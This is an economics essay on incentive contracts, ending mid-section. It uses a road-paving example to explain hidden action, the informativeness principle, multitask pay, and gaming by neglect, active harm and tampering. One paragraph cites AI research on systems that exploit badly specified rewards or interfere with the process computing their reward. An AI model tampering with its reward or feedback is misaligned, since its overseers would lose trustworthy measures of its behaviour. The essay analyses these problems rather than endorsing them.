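# Adding Measures and Random Audits to Incentive Contracts, and What They Leave Unmeasured

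## The contracting problem and three kinds of effect

An incentive contract ties what someone earns to measured results. People write such contracts when they hand work to somebody they cannot watch closely, such as a builder, a salesperson or a hospital manager. Developers do something similar when they train an AI system to raise a numerical score. The measure usually covers only part of what matters, and the rest can suffer. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies these arrangements, suggests paying on additional signals of good work, measuring more of the work, or checking it at random. Each remedy costs money and may shift the problem to parts of the work that nobody checks.

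Suppose a district council hires a contractor to resurface ten kilometres of rural road on a slope above farmland, and pays by the kilometre. Anyone with a measuring wheel can check the length. A base layer of sand and stone under the surface carries the load, and someone has to dig to measure its thickness. Nobody at the council has thought about drainage. If the finished road holds back water that used to run down the slope, or sends it all through one gap, fields downstream may flood.

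Real paving contracts are similar to this one but more careful. Hanna (2013), in *Quality-Related Pay Adjustment Factors for Pavements*, summarised replies from 37 US state highway agencies. For concrete roads, the agencies most often look at strength, thickness and smoothness. Their most common maximum bonus is 5 percent, and the few bonuses as high as 15 percent reward only smoothness. All the characteristics Hanna recommends for setting pay describe the pavement itself. None of these bonuses depends on where rainwater goes, though agencies may well deal with that in the design.

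Rao, Arroyo-Arroyo and colleagues (2022), in the World Bank guidelines *Green Roads for Water*, describe roads that act as dams because their builders did not anticipate the flow of water. Surveys along roads in upland Ethiopia and Uganda found between 8 and 25 places per ten kilometres with erosion, flooding, silt or waterlogging. In two low-lying coastal areas of Bangladesh, roads impeded drainage for 60 percent of farmers. Rao and colleagues point out that road engineers study water mostly for the damage it does to roads.

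### Hidden action, risk and the limits of punishment

The council is the principal, the party who delegates the work and bears its consequences. The contractor is the agent, who does the work and knows more than the principal about what was done. Their contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the agent's pay for each measured result. A signal is anything observed that pay can depend on, and a dimension is one aspect of the work or its consequences that the principal cares about. Length, base thickness and drainage are dimensions of the road, but so far only length provides a signal.

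The council sees a finished surface and never sees the laying of the base. Economists call this hidden action. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability*, writes the outcome as x = x(a, θ), where a is the agent's action and θ is chance. If the road cracks after two winters, the council cannot tell a thin base from a hard frost. Could it observe a directly, it would write a contract that penalises anything except the agreed action, and the problem would be over. Since it cannot, it has to treat the outcome as evidence about the action. (A result known as the informativeness principle settles when further evidence is worth paying on.)

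Why not make the contractor pay for every repair and let him worry about the base? One obstacle is risk aversion: most people will give up some average income to avoid large swings in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, put a price on this. Let pay be αx + β, where x is now the measured result, α the strength of the incentive and β a fixed sum. With one signal, the sure amount of money that the agent would accept in place of the contract is

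α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·α²·σ²

Here μ(t) is the expected signal when the agent puts in effort t, C(t) is the cost of that effort to him, r measures his risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise in the signal. The last term is the risk premium. Suppose the weather makes repair bills vary with a standard deviation of $100,000, and r is 0.00001 per dollar. A contractor who bears the whole bill needs an extra $50,000 to accept the risk. If he bears half, he needs $12,500. The council pays that premium, because otherwise he will not sign.

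The other obstacle is limited liability, a floor on the agent's payoff that keeps any punishment from exceeding what he has at stake. Holmstrom includes such a floor in his model because the agent's wealth limits what anyone can take from him. One of his examples, adapted to road building, shows why this matters. The contract calls for a base of 20 centimetres. The council digs one hole to measure it, and uneven ground adds between 0 and 5 centimetres to the reading, with all values equally likely. An honest contractor never gets a reading below 20, while one who lays the base s centimetres too thin (up to 5) gets one with probability s/5. If each missing centimetre saves him $40,000 and he cares only about average profit, a fine of $200,000 for any reading below 20 cancels the expected gain. But if he has only $120,000 to lose, leaving out one centimetre still saves him $40,000 and the expected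 fine is only $24,000, so he profits by laying the base too thin.

### Measured, foreseen and unforeseen effects

Length is a measured effect of the contractor's work. Base thickness is a foreseen effect, one the council knows matters but cannot measure cheaply. Digging can reveal it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of village road projects in Indonesia, Olken (2007) had engineers dig ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random spots in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. A principal with the money can turn a foreseen effect into a measured one, either on every job or through an audit, which is a costly check of something nobody observes routinely.

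Drainage is an unforeseen effect. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, distinguish an event that a person has not thought of from one that she has considered and given zero probability. Their test, applied here, is to tell the council that the road might or might not hold back water. The statement carries no information, so a council that had already dismissed the possibility would carry on as before, but one that had never thought of it might stop and send for an engineer.

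By this definition, the effect can be well known to others, as long as the council did not think of it when it signed. Engineers have written manuals on road drainage, and one conversation would make drainage a foreseen effect. The council does not know that the road will flood the fields, and it does not know that it does not know. Dekel and colleagues add a condition, written KU(E) = ∅, which says that nobody ever knows herself to be unaware of a specific event E. A sensible council can suspect that it has overlooked something, but it cannot suspect that it has overlooked drainage, because then it would have thought of drainage.

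This is why a remedy for costly measurement can fail completely on unforeseen effects. To order a measurement, someone has to specify what to measure, such as by telling an inspector to dig at a certain spot and compare the reading with 20 centimetres. With a larger inspection budget, the council will dig more holes in the roadbed, but no number of them will reveal a flooded field half a kilometre away.

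A remedy other than measurement may help. Herweg and Schmidt (2018), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a buyer who knows that her design may have flaws but doesn't know what they are. Bidders can often see them. In an auction on price alone, a bidder who has spotted a flaw does best to keep quiet, bid low, win, and renegotiate once the buyer can't easily switch to another firm. During Boston's Big Dig highway project, design flaws forced renegotiation in more than 3,200 cases and added $1.1 billion in unplanned construction costs. It is hard to establish how often contractors knew about the flaws beforehand, since none will admit it. Herweg and Schmidt propose paying bidders to reveal what they know. Before the award, bidders report flaws to an independent arbitrator, and a bidder who alone reports a flaw receives the profit he could have made by hiding it. If a rival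 reports it too, neither gets anything.

For this scheme, the buyer needs only an arbitrator who can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, not a list of possible flaws. The scheme doesn't address flaws that no bidder has noticed. Herweg and Schmidt extend it to pay bidders for searching, which raises the price.

Maskin and Tirole (1999) give a serious objection to treating unforeseen effects as a separate problem. They argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that an inability to foresee or describe future events need not prevent an optimal contract, provided the parties can assign probabilities to their own future payoffs. The council would only need to know that it had, say, a 5 percent chance of losing half a million dollars, even if it never imagined flooded fields. Dekel and colleagues think that assuming this kind of foresight fits poorly with unforeseen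 contingencies, although they also doubt that dropping the assumption would change the theory in interesting ways. The assumption seems demanding in the case of the road, because a council that has never thought about water has no obvious way to estimate either the probability or the size of the loss.

The objection does have a practical point, because a broad enough signal can capture an effect nobody has named. The council could make the contractor liable for any damage to neighbouring land over five years, which would cover floods without mentioning them. But the contractor would carry the risk of storms and of disputes with farmers, and would want a premium for it. Also, liability beyond the value of his assets would not deter him. Another line of theory uses no list of possible effects and evaluates a contract by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected payoff to the principal across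 all the actions that might turn out to be available to the agent.

### Neglect, active harm and tampering

Gaming means raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the principal's aims, or that harm them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, counts as gaming both "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. A contractor paid per kilometre can game the measure in several ways.

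He can neglect an unmeasured dimension by putting too little effort into it. He lays a thinner road base to reach the next kilometre sooner and leaves the old roadside ditches full of silt. Neglect does not always involve gaming. He might skip the ditches just to go home early, though the fields would still flood.

Active harm is doing something damaging because it improves the measured result. For example, hauling away excavated soil slows the crew down, so the contractor tips it into the ditch. Active harm can do more damage than neglect. Under neglect, effort can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited to what happens when the contractor leaves the ditch alone. A contractor who fills in ditches can make the fields worse off than if he had never come near them. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a factory example in which workers on piece rates may take too little care of shared machines or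 may actively abuse them.

Tampering corrupts the measure without changing the work. For example, the contractor might swap a core from the roadbed for a thicker one. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. More measurement of the same sort does little to prevent tampering, since the contractor can swap ten cores as well as one if nobody guards them. AI researchers make a similar distinction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates a system that exploits a badly specified reward from one that interferes with the process computing the reward. A more accurate reward fixes the first problem, but for the second, developers may have to secure the software, the hardware and the human feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019)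 also distinguishes altering the reward program from corrupting the feedback that updates it.

These problems can be hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement error. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if manipulation wastes resources, the best contract limits the waste by weakening the incentive, and that under certain assumptions about the cost of manipulation, the bonus is exactly the same as it would be with a noisy measure. So we can't tell from a weak bonus whether the principal was worried about manipulation or measurement error.

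### Did the harm fall, or did it move?

Suppose the council starts digging to check the base and pays on its thickness as well as on length. The base improves, but excavating to full depth produces more soil and leaves the crew less time, so more soil may end up in the ditch. That would be a shift, in which gaming or neglect moves from a newly measured dimension to one still unmeasured. Total harm can fall even when a shift occurs, as some invented figures show.

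| | Damage from thin base | Flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before digging | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| After, no shift | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| After, partial shift | $30,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| After, shift outweighs the gain | $30,000 | $130,000 | $160,000 |

A council that looks only at the base sees the same $70,000 improvement in all three cases. Good readings are ambiguous in other ways too. Bevan and Hood list four situations that a central authority cannot tell apart when reported results meet the target. In the road example, all may be well, the contractor may have built a good base but neglected something else, he may have made the base thick enough but used soft fill, or the readings may be false.

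To separate these, the council needs information that does not affect the contractor's pay and that he does not expect anyone to collect. Olken's study is a good model. He randomly chose some of 608 villages to face a guaranteed government audit, while the rest faced the usual chance of about 4 percent, and then sent his own engineers unannounced to both groups. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material goes missing when nobody steals any. Audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. They also raised the number of project jobs that went to relatives of project officials, which Olken reads as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another.

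It is harder to tell whether total harm fell, because weighing family hiring against missing gravel requires putting a price on both. Identifying a shift from one to the other requires a comparison with the unaudited villages. Without it, a rise in family hiring might be a local trend, just as extra flooding might be due to a wet year. The council could also mistake old floods for new ones if it looked at the fields only after the digging began.

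Unforeseen effects make this even harder, since even a careful study covers only what its designer thought to include. A road that flooded every field below it would show no missing spending if it cost exactly what the village reported. The best available evidence comes from methods that don't specify in advance which problems to look for. The surveys that Rao and colleagues cite followed roads and recorded any problems they found. In Indonesia, some villagers received a comment form with an open question about any other issue with the project, and the forms brought in hundreds of comments in each village. Such methods will still miss harm to people whom nobody asks and harm that comes late, such as a flood that happens once in twenty years.

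## When an extra signal is worth paying on

After two winters, the council can see whether its road has cracked. It could also pay an inspector to test the base, and then base the contractor's pay on both the cracks and the test result. Whether the test is worth the inspector's fee depends on what it adds to the evidence from the cracks.

### Pay that depends on one result

Holmstrom's 1979 model begins with a single result x, such as the value of the road after two winters. The agent receives a payment of s(x). His utility is U(s) − V(a), where V(a) is the burden of effort a. He is risk-averse, so each extra dollar adds less to U than the one before. Following the economist James Mirrlees, Holmstrom represents chance with a function f(x, a), the probability density of result x when effort is a.

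A principal who doesn't mind risk wants x − s(x) to be as large as possible on average. Two constraints limit her. The agent must be willing to sign, and the effort she wants must be the effort he would choose for himself. Holmstrom replaces this effort constraint with a simpler condition, that a small change in effort brings the agent no gain:

∫ U(s(x))·f_a(x, a) dx = V′(a)

Here f_a is the rate at which the density of x changes as effort rises. The left side is how much a little more effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay, and the right side is how much the effort itself lowers his utility.

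Now raise pay by one dollar at one particular x. The principal's expected bill rises in proportion to f. The agent's expected utility rises by U′·f, which makes him readier to sign, and his reward for extra effort rises by U′·f_a. Let λ be the value to the principal of loosening the signing constraint by one unit, and μ the value of loosening the effort constraint. In the best contract, cost and benefit balance at every x, so f = λ·U′·f + μ·U′·f_a. Dividing by U′·f gives the optimal-pay condition:

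1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ·f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

The left side is how many dollars it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility. It grows with his pay, so whatever raises the right side raises his pay. The constant λ sets the general level of pay. The likelihood ratio f_a/f measures how strongly a result points towards more effort. Suppose one more unit of effort raises the chance of one result from 10 to 12 percent and the chance of another from 2 to 3 percent. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second result earns higher pay, regardless of what the two results are worth to the principal.

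Holmstrom proves that μ is positive whenever effort is a burden and improves results, so a flat wage is never best, and the principal would always like the agent to work a little harder than he does under the contract. In his example, a repairman's effort sets how long a machine runs on average. If the principal could see effort, the repairman would be paid a flat wage of 1/4 and choose effort of 1. When she sees only the running time, he is paid 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and more if it runs longer. His effort falls to 1/2.

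In the model, the principal can calculate what a rational agent will do under the contract, so, as Holmstrom admits, it is not quite accurate to read the formula as her attempt to find out what the agent did. She pays as if she were drawing inferences because that is the cheapest way to make effort worthwhile for the agent.

### The informativeness principle

With a second signal y, the condition keeps its form, and the ratio becomes f_a(x, y, a)/f(x, y, a). Pay should depend on y whenever this ratio varies with y for a given x. Suppose the repairman's machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't look after, and y records which kind of part failed. For a machine that ran for time x, the ratio is x/a² if that part failed and x/a² − 1/a if one of his own parts did, so he should get more in the first case for the same running time.

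The ratio ignores y exactly when the density splits into two factors, only one of which involves effort:

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y)·h(x, a)

If y adds no information about effort a once x is known, statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to a. For example, y could be the report of a second inspector who merely copies the first inspector's figure, x, with occasional copying errors.

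Under the informativeness principle, a second signal has value unless the first is a sufficient statistic for both with respect to the agent's action. Holmstrom defines value to mean that a contract using both signals can make the principal and agent strictly better off than any contract using the first signal alone. He assumes that the second signal is free.

The principal can pay on a very noisy signal without putting much risk on the agent if she makes only a little of his pay depend on it. With the risk aversion assumed earlier for the road contractor, a gamble of $1,000 either way carries a risk premium of $5, and one of $100 carries a premium of 5 cents. Cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the incentive to a tenth but the premium to a hundredth, so some stake is small enough to be worthwhile. Holmstrom concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. He adds that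 the gain may vanish if the principal has already restricted herself to simple contracts, such as linear ones, and that his result does not show how large the gain is.

### The road with an inspector

Suppose, for example, that a contractor cares only about his average income and has nothing to lose, so his pay cannot fall below zero. Proper work on the road's base costs him $30,000 more than skimping and raises the chance that the road is sound after two winters from 0.5 to 0.8.

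If the council pays a bonus b for a sound road and nothing for a cracked one, proper work raises the contractor's expected pay by 0.3·b. That increase has to cover his cost of 3, so the bonus must be 10, and his expected pay is 0.8 × 10 = 8. He keeps 5 on average after his costs because the council cannot fine him when the road fails. Without limited liability, the council could charge him 5 in advance and offer the same bonus. Its net bill would then equal his cost of 3, and an inspector could not lower it further.

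Now the inspector drops a weight on the base and records how far the base sinks. The reading is good with probability 0.9 after proper work and 0.4 after skimping. Given the quality of the work, the reading is independent of whether the road cracks.

| Road | Reading | Chance with proper work | Chance with skimping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | 0.72 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Sound | Bad | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
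| Cracked | Good | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Cracked | Bad | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

With only two levels of effort, the chance of a given result under proper work divided by its chance under skimping replaces f_a/f. If the council pays only when both signals are good, the bonus must be 3/(0.72 − 0.20), or about 5.77. Expected pay is 0.72 × 5.77, or about 4.15. The inspector's test saves the council about 3.85 per road, so the council should pay no more than that for it.

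Putting all the money on the combination with the highest ratio is cheapest, because a bonus tied to an event with ratio R has an expected cost of 3R/(R − 1), which falls as R rises. The expected cost is 8 for a sound road alone (R = 1.6), 5.4 for the reading alone (R = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25), and 4.15 for the combination (R = 3.6). If the council could pay on only one of the two signals, it would do better to choose the reading, even though a sound road is what it wants.

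Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, generalizes this kind of comparison into a ranking. In one example, a worker's effort determines which of two outcomes a project has, and the firm cannot see the outcome directly. One instrument reports it correctly 70 percent of the time. A second gives no answer half the time and is right 80 percent of the time when it does answer. If the worker is risk-neutral and pay cannot go below zero, the firm does better with the second instrument. Getting full effort, which costs the worker 1, costs the firm about 2.67 with the second instrument and 3.5 with the first.

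For each possible reading of an instrument, Xia's test lists the probability of that reading under every outcome. One instrument is at least as cheap as another, whatever the agent's possible actions and their costs to him, if and only if each of the second instrument's lists is a weighted sum of the first's, with no negative weights. By this test, the patchy instrument is at least as cheap as the steady one.

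### Informative signals that are worth nothing

In the example, the council should inspect only sound roads, which gets the whole saving with a fifth fewer visits. Inspecting only cracked roads would save nothing, because the contractor already gets zero for a cracked road and cannot get less, even when a bad reading gives strong evidence of skimping. Holmstrom observes that investigating only after a poor result is nevertheless common practice.

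Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove the general rule that when a risk-neutral agent's pay has a floor, a signal has value only if it is informative where the likelihood ratio is highest, because the agent earns nothing anywhere else. In their numerical example, the ratio at high output is 8/3 whatever the signal, while at low output it is 1/3 or 2/3 depending on the signal. The best contract therefore ignores the signal, even though it is informative. They build a similar case with a risk-averse agent, which shows that the result comes from the floor on the agent's pay, not from his risk neutrality.

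Other limits on pay shrink the set of useful signals in different ways. In *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021) consider a manager whose pay cannot fall below zero or rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of output. The best contract gives investors a fixed repayment and the manager whatever remains. A further signal can only change the size of the repayment, and it should do so only if it provides information about effort beyond the fact that output covered the repayment. Investors noticed Enron's misleading accounts when it was already going bankrupt, too late for this kind of contract to use the news. Chaigneau and colleagues suggest that such limits help explain why real contracts leave out so much information.

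Another exception arises because Holmstrom checked only small changes in effort, a shortcut called the first-order approach. The shortcut fails when the agent's real temptation is to do something quite different. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) describes a manager who can back a project the firm is good at, shirk, or spend the firm's cash on a pet project that will probably fail. Records of office hours reveal shirking, but they are useless if the real temptation is the pet project, because the manager goes to the office for that too.

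Their repaired condition, global informativeness, requires a signal to affect the likelihood ratio between the action the principal wants and every other action the agent could take. An audit of which project received the money would meet this condition. A signal that meets it can still be worthless in special cases. In one of their examples, high output is evidence against one kind of misbehaviour when the signal is 1 and against another kind when it is 0. Shifting pay towards a signal of 1 makes the first kind less tempting and the second kind more tempting by the same amount, so the best contract leaves the signal out. This happens only when the two effects cancel exactly. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, wherever the wanted action needs incentives, a globally informative signal has value for all parameter values except a set of measure zero.

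The condition is harder for the council to meet than it looks, because checking it requires knowing every action the contractor might take.

Measuring the same thing more accurately can also weaken the incentive. Suppose the council pays $10,000 for each centimetre by which the measured base exceeds a target. Proper work gives a true thickness of 20 centimetres and skimping gives 18. The gauge can be off by up to 5 centimetres either way, with all errors equally likely. If the target is 22, proper work earns $4,500 on average and skimping earns $500. If the council buys a gauge that is never off by more than 1 centimetre, no honest reading can reach 22, so the payment gives the contractor no reason to do the job properly. With a target of 17, however, the better gauge raises the average extra pay for proper work over skimping from $14,000 to $20,000.

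Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) derive this pattern in *Does improved information improve incentives?* for contracts that pay nothing below a threshold. A more precise measure increases effort when the threshold is low and reduces it when the threshold is high, because an agent facing a high threshold needs luck as well as work to reach it. The council can lower the target when it buys the better gauge, but it then loses part of the saving, and the rest may not cover the gauge's price.

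### An agent who can shape every measure

Holmstrom's agent picks a single number, his effort, and accepts whatever distribution of results comes with it. In *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) let the agent choose the entire joint distribution f(x, y), where x now stands for all the things the principal values and y for all the measures a contract can use. This includes choosing how often a good reading goes with a bad outcome. They have chief executives in mind, and note that researchers often attribute sudden jumps in the distribution of company earnings around zero to managers' efforts to reach that mark. Managers could not produce such a jump if they could only shift a bell curve to the right.

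This control has a price. Let g be the distribution the agent would bring about if nobody gave him incentives. His cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from g to f, which is the average of ln(f/g) when results follow f. It is zero if he leaves things as they are and rises as he moves further away. Offered pay s(y), he chooses

f(x, y) = g(x, y)·e^U(s(y)) / constant

If the principal raises the pay for a reading by enough to give the agent one more unit of utility, the odds of that reading relative to any reading whose pay has not changed increase by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

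Let B(x) be the value of the outcome to the principal. If she can write x itself into the contract, the optimal pay satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = k + B(x) − s(x)

where k is a constant. The likelihood ratio has disappeared, and pay varies only with what the outcome is worth to her. If she can contract only on y, her best estimate takes the place of B(x):

1/U′(s(y)) = k + E[B(x) | y] − s(y)

A signal is valuable for the information it gives about the outcome the principal values, not about the agent's action. If the contract already pays on the outcome itself, further signals add no value. A separate bonus for good readings would only encourage the agent to produce good readings, which the principal doesn't want for their own sake.

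The two theories also weight measures differently. In Banker and Datar's classic 1989 approach, a measure gets more weight if it responds strongly to effort and has little noise. Revenue usually fluctuates more than expenses, so this approach would tend to give revenue less weight. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun weight each item by how much the owners care about it. Under their approach, owners who value a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar saved should base pay on plain net income, as many companies do.

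The theories disagree about the value of the inspector's test. In the worked example, the test saved 3.85 per road even though the council could already pay on the road's condition. The test would be worthless if the contractor could fine-tune every measure and the council cared only about the road's condition. A real paving contractor probably falls between these cases. He has more than two options, though fewer than a chief executive, and some of them may improve the reading without improving the base.

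Fine-tuning of this kind still leaves out an important sort of gaming. The agent's pay depends only on the reading y, so he has no reason to put effort into changing how y relates to the outcome x. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun note that contracts can therefore bring about only distributions in which f(x | y) = g(x | y). A given reading implies the same about the outcome after the principal starts paying on it as it did before, so she can allow for inflated readings by marking them down. That correction will fail if the easiest way to get a good reading breaks its usual link with the outcome.

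### Actions missing from the model

Suppose the contractor discovers an option the council never thought of. He can skimp on the base and pile an earth bank along the uphill edge of the road, which costs 2 more than skimping alone. The bank keeps water away from the base, so the road stays sound and the dry base is stiff when the inspector tests it. Both signals are good every time, but the water behind the bank escapes through a single gap and floods the fields below.

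If the council pays on the road alone, the contractor gets 10 − 2 = 8 from building the bank and 5 from proper work. If it pays on both signals, he gets 3.77 from the bank and 1.15 from proper work, so he builds the bank either way. Adding the inspector makes the contract cheaper but does not prevent the flood. Both signals are good 100 percent of the time with the bank and 72 percent of the time after proper work, so two good signals are weak evidence that he built the bank rather than doing proper work.

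The extra signal can also cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. Imagine a different trick that ruins the drainage, costs 3.2, guarantees a good reading and leaves the road with the same 0.8 chance of staying sound. When only the road counts, the trick yields 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, and the contractor prefers the 5 he gets from proper work. Once the reading counts too, the trick yields about 1.42 and proper work 1.15. Hiring the inspector has made flooding the fields profitable. (The contractor in these examples never divides his effort among tasks, which creates difficulties of its own.)

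Someone walking along the road would notice the earth bank. But the council's model includes only proper work and skimping, and neither affects the roadside. Under that model the walk provides no information about effort, so a council that applied the informativeness principle correctly would refuse to pay for it. If the council then learned about the bank, the same principle would make the walk worth paying for, because it distinguishes the bank from proper work. A bonus of 5.77 for two good signals and a clear roadside would restore proper work at an expected cost of 4.15, plus the price of the walk.

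Allowing more actions in the model solves only part of this problem. Xia's ranking holds for any set of actions, and the agent in Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model can produce any distribution of outcomes with enough effort. Both can cover unexpected ways of reaching a listed outcome, such as a new way of making a road last. But the principal must still list the possible outcomes, and that list leaves out unforeseen effects such as the flood.

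Uncertainty about the agent's options can reverse the principle. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) shows that a principal who does not know all the available actions and wants the best worst-case guarantee must generally link the pay of agents who work independently of one another.

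## Measuring one more task when effort is limited

A crew that spends the morning compacting the base of a road cannot spend it clearing ditches. If the contractor's pay depends on the base alone, the crew will probably put off the ditches. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their 1991 model to study this trade-off, and one of their main examples was the debate over paying American teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills in the test.

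### Pay rates when tasks compete

In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. His efforts together cost him C and bring the principal a benefit B. Each measured task gives a signal equal to the effort plus random noise. Pay is again linear, now with a separate rate for each signal (α₁, α₂ and so on) plus a fixed sum. The agent adds effort to a task until the last unit costs him as much as it earns him.

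Let B₁ be the benefit to the principal of one more unit of effort on task 1, and C₁ its cost to the agent. C₁₁ is the rate at which C₁ rises as he does more of task 1, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it rises as he does more of task 2. Doing more of one task makes the other harder if C₁₂ is positive and easier if it is negative.

When the tasks have no effect on each other's costs and the measurement errors are independent, the best pay rate for any task i is

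αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r·Cᵢᵢ·σᵢ²)

where r is the agent's risk aversion and σᵢ² the variance of the noise. With a perfect measure or an agent who doesn't mind risk, he should receive the full value of his effort. Noise lowers the rate, and so does a steep cost curve, because extra pay then brings little extra effort. Once the tasks interact, Holmstrom and Milgrom solve for all the rates together:

α = (I + r·[Cᵢⱼ]·Σ)⁻¹·B′

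Here α lists the pay rates, B′ lists the marginal benefits, [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of cost interactions, Σ is the matrix of noise variances, and I is the identity matrix. The right pay rate for one task now depends on how well the principal can measure the others.

Suppose the council has at last thought about the ditches but has no way to measure them. Task 1 is the base and task 2 is the ditches. The general solution becomes

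α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The top line of the formula is the council's gain at the base minus its loss at the ditches when it raises α₁ by just enough to get one more unit of effort on the base. Nobody pays the contractor for the ditches, so he has been clearing them only until another hour would become a burden, which is where C₂ = 0. The extra work on the base raises C₂ by C₁₂, so he cuts ditch work by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, which brings C₂ back to zero. The council therefore gains B₁ at the base and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ at the ditches.

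The extra unit also has two costs. It costs the contractor α₁ in effort, and to get it the council has to raise the pay rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which adds r·σ₁²·α₁ times that amount to the risk premium. Setting the gain equal to the sum of these costs and solving for α₁ gives the formula.

For example, let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ₁² all equal 1. If the tasks don't interact, the best rate for the base is 0.5. If they compete, with C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to 0.29. If they support each other, with C₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to 0.86. The tasks might support each other if an excavator can dig out the roadbed and open a drain on the same pass, so that paying for the base also gets some drainage done.

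If the tasks compete and ditch work is worth twice as much as work on the base, the best rate for the base is zero. If ditch work is worth even more, the formula gives a negative rate, which penalizes the contractor for a thicker base. But a contractor could make money from a negative rate by ruining the base at no cost to himself, so in practice the council would stop at zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why a principal might offer no incentive for a useful task that she can measure perfectly.

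Measuring the ditches would also change the best rate for the base. In the competing case with equal values, adding a ditch gauge as noisy as the base gauge raises the best rate for the base from 0.29 to 0.40, which is also the best rate for the ditches. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's observation that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality closely. If they couldn't monitor quality, they would have to pay less per piece or accept worse goods.

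The most extreme case is one where the agent's cost depends only on his total hours and not on how he divides them. Any positive rate for the measured task then draws every hour away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial builders often sign such clauses. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work. (They also mention a duller explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline.)

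The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without extra pay for it, which older models left out. If an agent did nothing for a flat wage, there would be no unpaid effort to withdraw.

### One measure, then two, then three

Suppose the length of the road is settled and the contractor has 12 crew-weeks to divide among the surface, the base and the drainage. The result of each task is the natural logarithm of the weeks he spends on it, so the first weeks add the most and each doubling of the weeks adds 0.69. He gives a weight of 1 to any task the council measures and pays for. He gives an unmeasured task a weight of 0.2, perhaps because he takes some pride in his work.

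The contractor does best for himself by dividing his 12 weeks in proportion to the weights, because the last hour on each task is then worth the same to him. If the council measures only the surface, the surface has a weight of 1 and the other two tasks have weights of 0.2, so he spends 12 × 1/1.4 = 8.57 weeks on it.

| Tasks measured | Surface | Base | Drainage | Total if tasks matter equally | Total if drainage counts double |
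|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 5.55 |
| Surface | 8.57 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Surface and base | 5.45 | 5.45 | 1.09 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| All three | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 5.55 |

Adding the base measure takes more than a third of the effort away from drainage. If the tasks matter equally, the council is still better off, with the total rising from 3.23 to 3.48, because the base had been getting so little work. Measuring drainage as well brings the total to 4.16.

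If drainage counts double, the second measure lowers the total from 3.77 to 3.57. The surface and the base together gain 0.705 and drainage loses 0.452, so adding the measure lowers the total whenever drainage matters more than about 1.56 times as much as each of the other tasks. This threshold rises to 2.81 if the contractor puts a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2 on unmeasured work, and falls to 1.11 if the weight is 0.5. It is lower for a more conscientious contractor because he has more unpaid work to give up.

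In the top row, with no measures, the contractor spreads his effort evenly and the council does as well as it would by measuring everything. This is because the example fixes his total effort at 12 weeks, so measures can only shift it between tasks. In reality, a contractor on a flat fee might send the crew home early, but he could hold back quite a lot before the council would do better with one or two measures. If the tasks matter equally, 8.8 weeks spread evenly are as good as 12 weeks with one measure, and 9.6 weeks are as good as 12 with two.

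The result also depends on keeping the weights on measured tasks at 1. A council that knew the value of drainage could measure the surface and the base but pay less for them. With weights of 0.5, the contractor would divide his time 5, 5 and 2, and the total would be 3.91. The council could also ignore the new measure, so a principal who knows what every task is worth and sets the pay rates correctly can't lose from having another free measure.

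So the danger is greatest for a council that has never thought about drainage. It sees the combined result for surface and base rise from 2.69 to 3.39 and has no reason to reduce the pay rates. It can't use the threshold of 1.56 without estimating what drainage is worth. The example also leaves out active harm, such as tipping soil into the ditches.

### Measures that point the right way

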